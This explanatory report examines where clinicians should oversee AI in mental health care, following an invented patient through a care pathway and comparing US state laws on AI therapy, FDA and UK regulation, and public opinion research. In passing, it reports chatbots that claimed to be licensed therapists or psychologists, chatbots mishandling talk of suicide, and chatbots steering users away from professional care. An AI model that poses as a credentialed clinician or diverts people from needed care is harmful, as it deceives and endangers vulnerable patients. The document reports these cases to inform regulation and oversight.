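# Where human oversight must be placed in AI-enabled health care pathways

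## What a care pathway is and how a person can oversee AI within it

A care pathway is the sequence of steps a patient goes through, from first contact with a service to discharge. Software can now do part of the work at nearly every step, including taking histories, scoring questionnaires, drafting treatment plans and holding conversations that resemble therapy. The people who design or regulate a pathway therefore have to decide which parts still need a clinician.

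Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when a risk calls for it. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that measure, a clinician's signature is worth little if the patient would have been just as safe without it.

### One patient's route

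Denise, an invented patient, is a 46-year-old school bus dispatcher in the United States with health insurance through her employer. For two months she has slept badly and lost interest in most things. Some of the software described below comes from England, where more public information about it is available.

She begins by referring herself. *Talking therapies* (2025), from the National Health Service (NHS), explains that a person in England with low mood can do this without a diagnosis. The first contact may well be with a chatbot. About 40% of England's public talking-therapy services use one called Limbic Access, according to *Information about the technologies* from NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments and devices to use. The chatbot takes contact details, checks eligibility and asks about symptoms.

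The chatbot screens people in the same conversation using the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire whose last question is about thoughts of death or self-harm. A competing product, Wysa's Digital Referral Assistant, also flags people who meet criteria set by the local service, so that a professional reviews their answers.

At the assessment, someone has to identify the patient's problem. Limbic Access can suggest a "problem descriptor", the NHS term for a label such as depression or panic disorder, but the NHS manual doesn't allow services to assign one before a full clinician-led assessment. NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025) lets services use both chatbots to gather information while evidence on them is collected. That evidence was limited. One study found that Limbic Access shortened clinical assessments by 12.7 minutes, but the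 review summarised in the database of INAHTA, a network of health technology assessment agencies, found no relevant information on quality and accuracy. The company Limbic itself advertises 92% "diagnostic reliability".

Denise's therapist then draws up a treatment plan. A 2026 work group of the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy reports that psychologists already use AI to write case conceptualizations, which explain what triggered a problem and what keeps it going.

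Generative chatbots can conduct the therapy sessions themselves. They compose their own replies, whereas older therapy chatbots choose from text that people wrote. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a trial of one generative chatbot, Therabot, whose users' symptoms fell more than those of people on a waiting list. This is a weak comparison, because people on a waiting list are not yet getting the treatment. Nicholas Jacobson, who worked on the trial, notes in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* that staff also watched over Therabot, and adds that no generative AI is ready to operate alone in mental health care.

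Medication is the next step. Some systems now recommend prescription renewals, but software that helps set a dose is easier to find outside psychiatry. American billing codes already cover AI for insulin dosing, according to *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, from the American Medical Association (AMA), which publishes the codes. Insulin dosing suits software because it can be adjusted to blood glucose readings. Antidepressants have no equally convenient measure. The psychiatrist Daniel Barron, writing in the Academy's collection, observes that a cardiologist can adjust a drug based on blood pressure readings, whereas the data in mental health care are often subjective and scattered over time.

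At two in the morning in the fifth week, Denise types to her chatbot that she would rather not wake up. Software can search for statements like this and hand the case to a person, which is called escalation, but someone has to be awake to take it. Stade, Stirman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare* that detecting suicide risk is one of the older uses of machine learning in the field.

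Denise's insurer must decide whether to pay for twelve more sessions. A program can compare the request with the plan's coverage rules and approve or refuse it. A refusal can end treatment, just as a clinician's decision can, and Denise may never find out whether a person looked at her file.

Discharge is the last step. A program can plot her PHQ-9 scores and show that she has stayed well for two months, but the scores are not enough to decide whether she is ready to stop therapy. In 2024, Stade and colleagues listed deciding when to end therapy among the skills that language models lacked, along with interpreting fidgeting or eye-rolling.

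### Five ways for a person to be involved

Kinds of oversight are easier to compare when the task stays the same and only the clinician's part changes. Denise's therapist wants to treat her insomnia with a structured form of cognitive behavioural therapy. One component is sleep restriction, in which Denise keeps a sleep diary, spends only about as many hours in bed as she sleeps, and lengthens that window as her sleep improves. Setting the window is a small decision, but a window that is too short leaves her exhausted at work, and in a person with a history of mania, lost sleep can trigger an episode.

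| The clinician's part | What happens to Denise's sleep schedule |
|---|---|
| Doing the task | The therapist reads the diary and writes the schedule. Software at most collects the diary entries. |
| Approving each output | Software drafts a schedule every week. Denise sees it only after the therapist has approved or changed it. |
| Deciding at a checkpoint | Before the first schedule, the therapist decides whether sleep restriction is safe for Denise. Software then adjusts the hours each week without asking again. |
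| Answering a trigger | Software sets and adjusts the hours, and hands the case to the therapist if Denise reports racing thoughts or sleeps under five hours a night. |
| Reviewing afterwards | Denise follows each schedule at once. A clinician later reads all of them, or a sample. |

These arrangements fail in different ways. A checkpoint protects Denise only from dangers the therapist could have seen that day. A trigger helps only if the software detects the problem. Retrospective review comes too late to change this week's schedule, though it may protect the next patient. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of work systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns across many cases and then retrain or redesign the system.

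They also distinguish two jobs that are easy to confuse. In a handover, a person takes over where the software has failed or reached the limit of its competence, and has to understand the situation quickly. This is mostly what a therapist does when answering a trigger. In error detection, a person has to notice that an output is wrong and decide whether to override it. A therapist who approves forty drafts a week has to do this without any signal showing which drafts are wrong.

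Real services combine these arrangements. Stanford HAI's *Pathways to Governing AI Technologies in Healthcare* (2024) describes a 2024 workshop where some participants suggested the medical laboratory as a model. In a laboratory, a physician is responsible for the machine, staff run regular quality checks on it, and a person looks at any result outside the expected range.

Writers in this debate use the phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" loosely. Strictly, a human in the loop approves each output before it takes effect, while a human on the loop supervises the system as a whole and steps in on flagged cases. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, illustrate the second with software that processes reports of non-serious side effects in drug trials and passes on the ones it cannot handle. But Stade and colleagues use "human in the loop" for both a therapist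 who edits every message and a provider who watches a chatbot and takes over when necessary. Patients therefore learn little from a promise of a human in the loop unless they are told which row of the table it refers to.

### Grades of autonomy

The most widely used grading of medical AI in the United States is part of Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the American Medical Association's billing code set. Since 2022, CPT has classified AI services as assistive, augmentative or autonomous, and 43 codes now use these categories. A panel revised the definitions in May 2026, partly because physicians wanted to know when they had to interpret an output themselves.

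Under the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, assistive software supplies clinically relevant data and leaves all interpretation to the clinician. A program that highlighted passages about hopelessness in a transcript of Denise's session would probably belong here. Augmentative software derives something new, such as a score or a risk category, without drawing a conclusion from it; a depression score computed from her speech would be an example. Autonomous software draws the conclusion itself, and it has three levels:

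- At Level I the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician accepts or rejects it.
- At Level II the software is about to act, and the physician gets a reasonable chance to stop it, for instance through an alert.
- At Level III the software acts and carries on unless a physician intervenes, while the physician reviews its performance, typically over many actions.

The word "autonomous" can mislead here because it ordinarily describes AI whose output takes effect without a clinician approving the individual case. Levels II and III fit that description, but Level I does not because nothing happens to the patient until a physician agrees.

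Stade and colleagues have a version for mental health, borrowed from self-driving cars, with assistive, collaborative and fully autonomous stages. Their example is insomnia therapy. At the assistive stage, the model collects the week's sleep diary before an ordinary session. At the collaborative stage, it drafts the sleep schedule and the reasons for it, and the therapist reviews and tailors both. At the autonomous stage, it delivers the whole course of treatment. They identify a danger at each stage: extra supervision work for the therapist at the first, busy therapists who stop checking drafts at the second, and a missed suicide risk at the third. The two schemes differ in the middle stage, where "augmentative" describes a kind of output and "collaborative" describes a division of labour.

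Schuster, Plessen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Are Coming*, think the comparison with cars fits therapy badly because therapy depends on meaning and on the particular person, and has different goals. They propose five levels. A level 3 system can work across several sessions but needs continuous human oversight. A level 4 system handles most of a typical case over months and calls a human in uncertain situations, such as a crisis, but cannot make high-stakes decisions. They regard level 5, complete therapy for almost any patient, as purely hypothetical with current technology. They also warn that a technically capable system might deliver a therapy faithfully and still help patients less than a therapist would.

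### Who can require oversight

In the United States, no single body governs Denise's entire care pathway. State licensing boards decide who may practise medicine, psychology or counselling, and they can discipline those people. A board can hold Denise's therapist accountable for approving a bad AI-written plan, but it cannot discipline the AI program, which has no licence.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software intended to diagnose or treat, and can make oversight a condition of sale. In 2026 it cleared Motivista, a prescription app for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia (such as loss of motivation), only as an addition to clinician-managed outpatient care (Kuntz, 2026, *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms*). Motivista is not a conversational AI. In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a status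 page from an app company, Moen (2026) counted 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list in September and found no generative product for a mental health condition among them. MedTech Dive reported the same month that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

The FDA is still working out its approach, and its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither binding nor draft guidance. The paper rates a product on two scales, the harm a wrong output could do and how independently the product acts. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the independence scale, which runs from giving information, through directing someone's action, to acting under supervision and finally acting alone. Products for patients may need tighter controls than products for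 clinicians, because a patient is less likely to recognise a mistake. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts among legal experts about the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, an area where device law overlaps with professional licensing.

Consumer protection agencies, mainly the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general, can act against a company that deceives its customers. They matter most for general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which their makers do not sell as health services. Insurance regulators can set rules for how an insurer decides to refuse coverage. State insurance departments do this for many private plans, but not for plans that large employers fund themselves, so which regulator is responsible for Denise's twelve sessions depends on how her employer pays for coverage.

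The UK and the European Union rely mainly on device law and AI law. In the UK, a chatbot with a medical purpose may be regulated as a device, while a similar one without such a purpose is not, according to *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) from the MHRA, the country's device regulator. The MHRA cites research in which 37% of adults had used an AI chatbot for their mental health or wellbeing. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

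### Four positions

The disagreement is over where on this route Denise must meet a clinician.

1. Only licensed professionals should provide therapy, and software should keep to supporting work such as notes and scheduling.
2. AI may take part in treatment, but a clinician should be involved in every interaction, a view close to that of the psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman, who writes in the Academy's collection that a human must always be in the loop.
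3. The law should require a clinician's decision only at defined steps, in keeping with Barron's argument that the right amount of supervision depends on the task.
4. Case-by-case review should end once a system has proved itself, which the law professor Hank Greely would accept if its promoters can show that care is at least as good without it.

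## The case for allowing only licensed people to provide therapy

Supporters of the strictest AI laws want the therapist licensing rule to cover software too. Because states license people, not chatbots, the rule bars a chatbot from providing therapy, however well it might do so.

### Why supporters think a licence matters

Denise is badly placed to judge the help she gets because she is exhausted, tells her therapist things she has told nobody else, and may well blame herself if the treatment fails. Through licensing, the state does some of the judging for her. It checks a therapist's training beforehand, sets rules on confidentiality, and can end a therapist's career over serious misconduct, a penalty that can't apply to a chatbot. The California Behavioral Health Association made a version of this argument in a release from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote California's bill.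 It said that technology should support the relationship between a clinician and a client, and that qualified professionals should make the clinical decisions.

Supporters also point to chatbots that have posed as clinicians. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to investigate "therapist" characters on Character.AI and Meta's platforms, some of which claimed to hold licences. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis, *SB 903* (2026), describes chatbots that claimed to be licensed doctors and psychologists while giving users medical advice. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026) raises the concern that people rely too heavily on "AI therapists" with no clinical oversight, in some cases with tragic results. Researchers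 have also found chatbots mishandling talk of suicide.

Social workers led the campaign in Nevada. *AI regulation in Nevada*, by the state chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, describes a market flooded with platforms that claimed to offer therapy but had no credentials, oversight or accountability.

These arguments don't all support the same law. If the problem is chatbots that falsely claim credentials, a state can ban those claims and still allow other chatbots. The argument from accountability supports a broader law, because even a chatbot that is clearly labelled as software has no licence for a board to revoke. But there are other ways to hold someone responsible, since a state could fine the company or a device regulator could pull the product from the market. To justify a ban, supporters must also argue that these other tools are too weak or too slow for people as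 vulnerable as therapy clients. That is a reasonable claim about 2025, when the first bans passed, but it may not remain true.

Supporters also have an economic interest. According to the National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025), the stated aims of the Illinois law included protecting the jobs of the state's thousands of behavioural health providers. This interest doesn't make the safety argument wrong, but it is a reason to check whether each restriction protects patients or only providers.

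### What Illinois forbids

The Illinois law became the model for bills elsewhere. It took effect on 1 August 2025 (Illinois General Assembly, *HB1806*, 2025). The law, *Public Act 104-0054*, prohibits any person or company from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in Illinois, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy.

A second set of rules covers the professionals themselves. A licensed professional may not let AI do any of four things:

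- make independent therapeutic decisions, such as deciding that Denise is ready to stop treatment;
- interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication, such as coaching Denise between sessions;
- generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans, unless the professional reviews and approves them;
- detect emotions or mental states, for instance by estimating from Denise's voice how depressed she is.

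Only the item on recommendations and treatment plans makes an exception for AI output that a therapist has reviewed. Denise's therapist may use a sleep schedule that software drafted, after checking it, but may not let a chatbot talk Denise through it, even if the therapist reads every word afterwards. The therapist also may not approve the schedule once and then let the software adjust it each week, because each adjustment is a new recommendation that nobody has approved.

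The ban on detecting mental states could inadvertently cover suicide-risk alerts. Suppose a clinic's messaging system scans patients' notes overnight and alerts the on-call therapist when somebody sounds suicidal. The program never talks to patients or makes treatment decisions, but it is arguably detecting a mental state. The act lets professionals use AI to analyse data for trends and progress, but the data must be anonymised, so an alert couldn't tell the therapist which patient was at risk.

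AI may otherwise help in two ways. *Administrative support* covers appointments and reminders, billing and insurance claims, and messages about logistics that contain no therapeutic advice. *Supplementary support* covers other tasks that involve no therapeutic communication, such as keeping records, writing therapy notes and organising referrals. In both cases the professional remains fully responsible for the system's output and use of data.

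A professional who uses AI for supplementary support needs the client's consent if the session is recorded or transcribed. For example, a therapist who wants software to write up notes from a recording must tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what purpose, and the client must explicitly agree. The client can withdraw consent later. Accepting a general terms-of-use agreement or closing a pop-up window doesn't count as consent.

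The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate violations and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each, based partly on the harm done. The act has no provision for patients to sue.

Three kinds of help are exempt. Religious leaders can offer explicitly faith-based counselling, as long as nobody presents it as clinical treatment. People who have lived through mental illness or addiction can offer peer support, meaning encouragement and guidance without clinical intervention. Publishers can offer self-help and educational materials, as long as they don't present them as therapy. A chatbot can't use the exemptions for religious leaders or peer support, but its maker might well try to use the one for self-help.

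### What counts as therapy

What these laws cover depends on how they define therapy, and the Illinois definition is broad. It includes services "to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". The word "improve" could cover a great deal, including a meditation course. "Therapeutic communication" is also broad. It includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress, if the exchange takes place in a clinical or professional setting and is intended to address a mental health concern.

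That test of intention works well enough for people. A psychologist who asks how a client slept is probably treating the client, and a neighbour who asks the same thing is not. The test is harder to apply to a chatbot that responds the same way in both situations. A regulator would have to look at what the company built the chatbot for, or what it told customers, and the company has some control over how both look.

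Nevada instead ties its definition to the professions. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) defines professional mental or behavioural health care as diagnosing, treating or preventing mental illnesses and emotional or behavioural disorders, in ways typical of a licensed provider's work. The practical question is whether a person would need a credential to do what the software does.

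The Illinois list of licensed professionals ends with anyone else the state authorises to provide therapy, "except for a physician". Read literally, this exception seems to free psychiatrists from the four restrictions, but it would also bar them from offering therapy, which legislators are very unlikely to have intended. Nevada's act avoids the problem by naming psychiatrists among the providers it restricts.

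### Why the counts of state bans differ

Published counts of states that have banned AI therapy disagree, partly because people use "ban" for different kinds of rules. Nevada's law, which came before the Illinois act, is a ban in the ordinary sense. Wilson Sonsini's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025) reports that Governor Joe Lombardo signed it on 5 June 2025 and that it took effect on 1 July.

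Nevada bars companies from making available any AI system that is "specifically programmed" to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. They also may not state or imply that a system can provide such care, or call a chatbot a therapist, counsellor or psychiatrist. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $15,000. An unlicensed person who uses the title "therapist" faces the same maximum, which fits the supporters' argument that they are only applying the rule for people to software.

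Nevada is stricter with clinicians than Illinois in one respect, because its act does not include the Illinois permission for AI to draft a treatment plan for approval. A Nevada provider may use AI in connection with direct patient care only for administrative tasks, such as scheduling, billing and organising session notes, and must independently check the accuracy of AI-produced records and notes. A provider who breaks these rules commits unprofessional conduct and faces discipline by a licensing board. Nevada also bars public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of counsellors, psychologists or social workers.

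Tennessee's SB 1580 appears to regulate only advertising. It bars companies from presenting an AI system to the public as a qualified mental health professional, but it doesn't restrict the system's conversations with users. Some counts include the law among bans on AI therapy, which is misleading if the reader takes a ban to mean that a chatbot can't treat anybody.

Utah instead permits mental health chatbots under conditions set by HB 452, passed in 2025. The law covers generative chatbots that hold conversations like those a person might have with a therapist, if the company says they can help with mental health conditions or a reasonable user would think so. The company must disclose that the chatbot is not human, may not sell users' identifiable health information, and may not use what people type to target advertising at them. A company that files a detailed safety policy with the state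 and follows it also gets a defence against accusations of practising without a licence. One element of that policy is the involvement of licensed therapists in developing the chatbot, but Utah doesn't require a clinician in each conversation.

Colorado, Maine and Vermont also have acts on AI and mental health care, and Rhode Island's S 2197 deals with the same subject. Other states have considered copying Illinois. In a January 2026 comparison, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses several kinds of therapist, found that a Pennsylvania bill used essentially the same definitions of administrative and supplementary support as Illinois's. Checking whether each statute restricts the product, the advertising or the clinician is safer than counting states.

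### The same reply in four states

Suppose a man tells a chatbot late at night that his heart is racing because he has a staff meeting in the morning and is sure he will be fired. The chatbot replies that this sounds exhausting. It suggests writing down the thought that scares him most, listing the evidence for and against it, and going to the meeting for ten minutes instead of calling in sick.

This is decent advice. Testing a frightening thought against the evidence is a standard exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy, and going to the meeting is a small exercise in exposure, which means approaching what one fears. Whether the reply is legal depends on the state and on who supplies the chatbot.

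| State | An app sold as an AI therapist | A general-purpose chatbot | A therapist's chatbot for clients between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Illegal, because no licensed professional conducts the therapy | Probably legal if the company doesn't offer it as therapy, though the broad definition leaves some doubt | Illegal, because AI is communicating therapeutically with a client |
| Nevada | Illegal, both for what the app does and for what the company claims | Probably legal, because nobody programmed it specifically for mental health care | Illegal, and the therapist faces discipline |
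| Tennessee | The reply is legal, but selling the app as a mental health professional is not | Legal | Legal if nobody presents the chatbot as a mental health professional |
| Utah | Legal if the company meets the rules on disclosure, privacy and advertising | Probably outside the law, unless a reasonable user would take it for a mental health service | Legal on the same conditions as the app |

The man receives the same words in every case in the table. Illinois and Nevada prohibit the version that a therapist is responsible for, but probably allow the version that no clinician is responsible for. Supporters can answer that clients trust a tool more when it comes from a therapist, and so deserve more protection from it. Still, a rule meant to bring therapy under professional control places the strictest limits on chatbots that professionals have chosen.

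If the reply opens with "As a licensed therapist", the advice is no better or worse, but the claim could break Nevada law if the company knowingly caused it. Tennessee's law is aimed at this kind of claim. In Utah, the claim would be hard to reconcile with the duty to disclose that the user is talking to software.

### California's vetoed bill

California's legislature came close to following Illinois but ended up with something milder. In January 2026, Padilla introduced SB 903, which had the same title as the Illinois act and much the same content. Psychologists' and family therapists' associations backed it. The earliest version in CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026) would have allowed only licensed professionals to provide therapy to the public and let the state impose civil penalties on anyone else who did.

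Legislators amended the bill repeatedly. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), still generally limited AI to administrative and supplementary support. But a licensed professional's review and approval could now make several other uses legal: therapeutic decisions, diagnoses and treatment plans, detecting emotions, and triage (judging how urgently somebody needs care and at what level). A chatbot could hold therapeutic conversations without that approval if the FDA had cleared it for the purpose and it complied with federal health privacy law. By Moen's count, no generative product had such clearance, so none would have qualified for the exception at first. Still, the exception gave companies a standard they could try to meet, which the Illinois act does not.

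The definition of therapy also narrowed. SB 903 covered services to diagnose or treat a mental health or substance use disorder. It omitted the word "improve", which appears in the Illinois definition, and exempted general wellness education. The examples of therapeutic communication no longer included reassurance or empathy.

Denise's first contact with a service shows how fine the distinctions in the rules are. A chatbot could have given her the PHQ-9, added up the score and sent it to a licensed professional. It could also have suggested that she talk to one if she expressed a serious concern. But without a professional's approval, it could not have used her score to decide how urgent her case was. Software that moved her to the front of the queue because of her answer about self-harm would arguably have broken this rule, even though most people would want her moved.

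Under SB 903, clinicians would also not face discipline for a violation caused by the tool itself if their employer required them to use it. The employer was responsible for deploying the tool lawfully. However, the bill no longer included civil penalties, and enforcement fell mainly to the professional licensing boards, which have more experience with disciplining therapists than with software companies.

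The Assembly passed the bill 74 to 1 on 30 August 2026, and the Senate agreed to the final version 40 to 0 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. Both votes were well above the two-thirds needed in each house to override a veto, but overrides are rare.

AB 1979 became law on the same day, according to CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026). The bill, sponsored by the California Nurses Association, addresses a different concern, that software will override clinicians. The July version, summarised in the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), required health facilities, clinics and group practices to take reasonable steps so that licensed professionals could still use their own judgement when software informs a patient's care. It applies across health care and doesn't restrict who can provide therapy. Johnson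 (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, places the governor's decisions that week in a wider set of laws limiting how employers can use AI to fire, overrule or monitor workers.

Clinicians may benefit little from a right to use their judgement if they fear the consequences of using it. Newsom also vetoed AB 2575, which addressed protection for clinicians who override a system's advice and responsibility when they follow it. The physician Azra Bihorac points out this gap in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). California law now supports a therapist who disagrees with the software, but without the specific protections that AB 2575 was meant to add.

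California still restricts what chatbots can claim. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) extended older laws against the false use of medical titles to AI. Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* explains that a company that develops or deploys AI may not state or imply that a licensed health professional is providing the output. Another 2025 law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots, which are built for ongoing social conversation, to make disclosures and have safety protocols. After the veto, California's rules on who may give therapy are closer to Tennessee's than to Illinois's.

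### Products that fall outside the bans

The bans are easiest to apply to a company that openly sells AI therapy, but such a company can change how it describes its product. It could call the product a wellness coach and drop the word "therapist" from its website without changing the conversations, and then it can argue in Illinois that it offers self-help. Nevada has a similar exemption for self-help products that don't claim to provide professional care.

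General-purpose chatbots are a bigger gap because so many people use them. Nevada's phrase "specifically programmed" seems to leave them out, but a company that hires psychologists to train its model on conversations about anxiety has arguably done some specific programming. If that training brings a chatbot under the law, companies have a reason not to improve how their chatbots respond to people in distress.

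Supporters can fairly reply that the advertising rules still have some effect when a product escapes the rest of the law, because a person who knows that an app is not a therapist may be quicker to look for one. Legislators also have good reason to leave self-help alone, since a law broad enough to cover every comforting conversation would also cover workbooks and meditation recordings. The most convincing reply is that a state can regulate general-purpose or companion chatbots through a separate law, as California did with SB 243, without first settling whether they provide therapy. But supporters who make this argument concede that a licensing rule can't protect most of the people who talk to chatbots about their mental health.

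### Enforcement

A chatbot company can be harder to oversee than a local therapist, whom a licensing board can call to a hearing. The company may be based in another state or country and have millions of private conversations that no inspector will read. Illinois and Nevada set their maximum fines per violation, so the total could be large if each conversation counted as a violation, but neither act specifies how to count violations.

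The early effects came mostly from companies' own decisions. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that some apps had blocked users in states with bans, while others had changed nothing and were waiting for the law to become clearer. Supporters can call the first group a success because those companies obeyed the law without the expense of a prosecution. But the companies most willing to obey are probably also the more careful ones.

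Officials can also use consumer protection law. In August 2025 the Texas attorney general relied on it to open an investigation into whether Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental health tools. Officials don't have to define therapy to use this approach, but they do have to show deception, so they can't use it against a company that markets a bad product honestly.

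### Shortages and future evidence

Critics also object that the bans would limit patients' access to care. TechNet, a technology trade group, argued that SB 903 would create a bottleneck by making clinicians approve so much of what AI does (So, 2026, *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*). The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* warns that Nevada could be prematurely denying its residents a safe and effective treatment.

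Supporters know about the shortage of providers. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, notes that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, and that more people are turning to chatbots as a result. It treats this as a reason to regulate, because people who can't find a therapist are the most likely to accept a poor substitute. This is a good argument against poor substitutes, but it gives no reason to keep out a chatbot that has been shown to help. The Illinois act doesn't distinguish between the two.

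A supporter could reply that no chatbot has yet earned that description and legislators can change the law when one does, but somebody has to run the trials first. Even a supervised study like the Therabot trial would be hard to reconcile with the Illinois ban on direct therapeutic communication, and the act has no exemption for research. SB 903 had one for academic and nonprofit institutions. Illinois legislators have drafted an amendment to add a limited exemption. Its findings, published by the Illinois General Assembly, state that research with appropriate safeguards need not compromise consumer protection.

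## The case for a clinician in every interaction

A state could let software take part in therapy but require a clinician to be involved each time. However, people who want a clinician in every interaction often disagree about what the clinician should do.

### Three demands that sound alike

Suppose Denise writes on a Sunday evening that she has called in sick again and feels like a fraud.

Some people want a human to answer the patient. Software might retrieve her sleep diary, but a person would choose the words, as a therapist does in an ordinary session or in therapy by typed message. Illinois in effect requires this by barring AI from therapeutic communication with clients. Participants made a milder request in focus groups that National Voices, a coalition of health charities, held for the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body that the MHRA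 set up in 2025. According to the MHRA's summary of the evidence, they wanted to be able to speak to a person, and to opt out of AI, where they needed to.

Others would let software write the answer as long as a person approves it before Denise sees it. Koko, an online peer-support service, reported in January 2023 that it had tried this with about 4,000 people. A language model drafted replies, and volunteers, who were not clinicians, decided whether to send them. Makers of note-taking software follow the same rule for medical records. Satya Raghuvanshi of Accurx says in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* that clinicians sign off every note the company's software writes. The American Psychological Association's 2025 ethical guidance for practitioners comes closest to requiring this. It tells psychologists to use AI to support their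 judgement rather than replace it, and leaves them responsible for the final decision. That duty is harder to apply to the fortieth message of an evening than to a treatment plan.

A third group would let the chatbot answer Denise at once and have a person read the whole conversation later. Staff in the Therabot trial read the chatbot's messages after it had sent them. In addition to its sign-off rule, Accurx audits a random sample of notes each month, which is cheaper than auditing them all.

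Denise will already have received any bad advice by Monday, so stopping errors from reaching patients requires a human to write each message or approve it before it is sent. Reading the messages afterwards may be enough if the main aim is for a clinician to know how Denise is doing.

### Stopping errors before they reach the patient

The best argument for involving a clinician in every interaction is that designers don't have to predict where the danger will come from, as they must when they rely on triggers and checkpoints.

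Denise might tell the chatbot that she finally has some energy and repainted the kitchen at three in the morning, and the chatbot might congratulate her. A therapist who knows she is on a sleep-restriction schedule might see the message as a sign that a manic episode is starting. The system probably has no trigger for a message about painting a kitchen, but a therapist who saw the draft reply could hold it back and call her.

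Many health professionals share the instinct behind this argument. The MHRA gathered 117 people from 31 professional and provider organisations for discussions in early 2026, and participants repeatedly said that AI should support clinical judgement and that professionals should remain accountable. They also worried that busy staff would trust the software too much and that junior staff might not feel able to challenge it. The kitchen example works only if the therapist notices, and experiments on reviewers show that supporters can't take that for granted.

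### What the public asked for

Supporters can also say that the public agrees with them. The most thorough recent evidence, from the UK, partly supports this claim.

The National Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people over a year, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint to accelerate safe* (2026). Most of them probably answered a survey rather than debating the subject, since the three largest surveys reached 8,000 members of the public, another 2,214 UK adults and 2,027 NHS staff. The survey of 2,214 adults found that every use of AI it asked about was less acceptable without human oversight, and the drop was largest for high-risk clinical uses. People were least comfortable with AI that decides who gets seen first.

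The Health Foundation, a charity that acted as the Commission's research partner, also commissioned workshops where people had time to learn about the subject and debate it. The polling company Ipsos ran them in March and April 2026 with 78 members of the public in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff. *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants largely supported AI in health care, but only with strong safeguards, and considered accuracy and human oversight essential. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities for AI* reports that participants put both ahead of faster adoption.

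The condition that came out of the Commission's work was "meaningful human oversight", and the workshop participants wanted regulation in proportion to risk, with more scrutiny for high-risk tools and a quicker route for the rest. A rule that requires the same clinician time for a breathing exercise as for a conversation about suicide doesn't fit that approach well. The public did not ask for a human in every interaction, and its answer looks closer to the third position, which requires a clinician's decision at defined steps.

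Supporters can reply that much of this research concerned AI in health care generally, and that people may want more human involvement in therapy than in reading scans. The National Voices groups discussed a note-taker, a triage and booking system and a diagnostic tool. Even so, the unpaid carers among the 26 participants said that AI has trouble with emotional context and nuance, which would matter even more in therapy.

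In March 2026, a poll of 2,093 UK adults for King's College London's *Use of AI in healthcare* found that one in seven had used a chatbot instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service, mostly out of convenience or curiosity. No clinician takes part in those conversations. In another survey, reported in Clinical Services Journal's *Public back new NHS App functions, but many remain cautious about AI*, 49% said they would use a proposed NHS App feature, an AI "Doctor in Your Pocket", for non-urgent care, and 32% said they would not.

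Many people will take advice from software, at least when the problem seems small, but that doesn't show that they should. A significant minority of the people who had used a chatbot in place of the NHS said it had steered them away from professional care, which is a reason to want human oversight.

### How many clinicians it would take

Some arithmetic helps to test TechNet's warning about a bottleneck.

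One US therapy service logged 352,649 AI conversations in ten months, or about 35,000 a month. If a clinician needs five minutes to read each one, reading them all takes about 2,900 hours a month. The table adds the other two demands, that a clinician approve each reply or hold the conversation personally. The times per conversation are assumptions. Approval is based on 20 replies at 30 seconds each, and holding the conversation is assumed to take half an hour. A full-time month is 160 hours.

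| What the clinician does | Minutes per conversation | Hours a month | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the conversation afterwards | 5 | 2,900 | 18 |
| Approves each message before it goes out | 10 | 5,900 | 37 |
| Holds the conversation | 30 | 17,600 | 110 |

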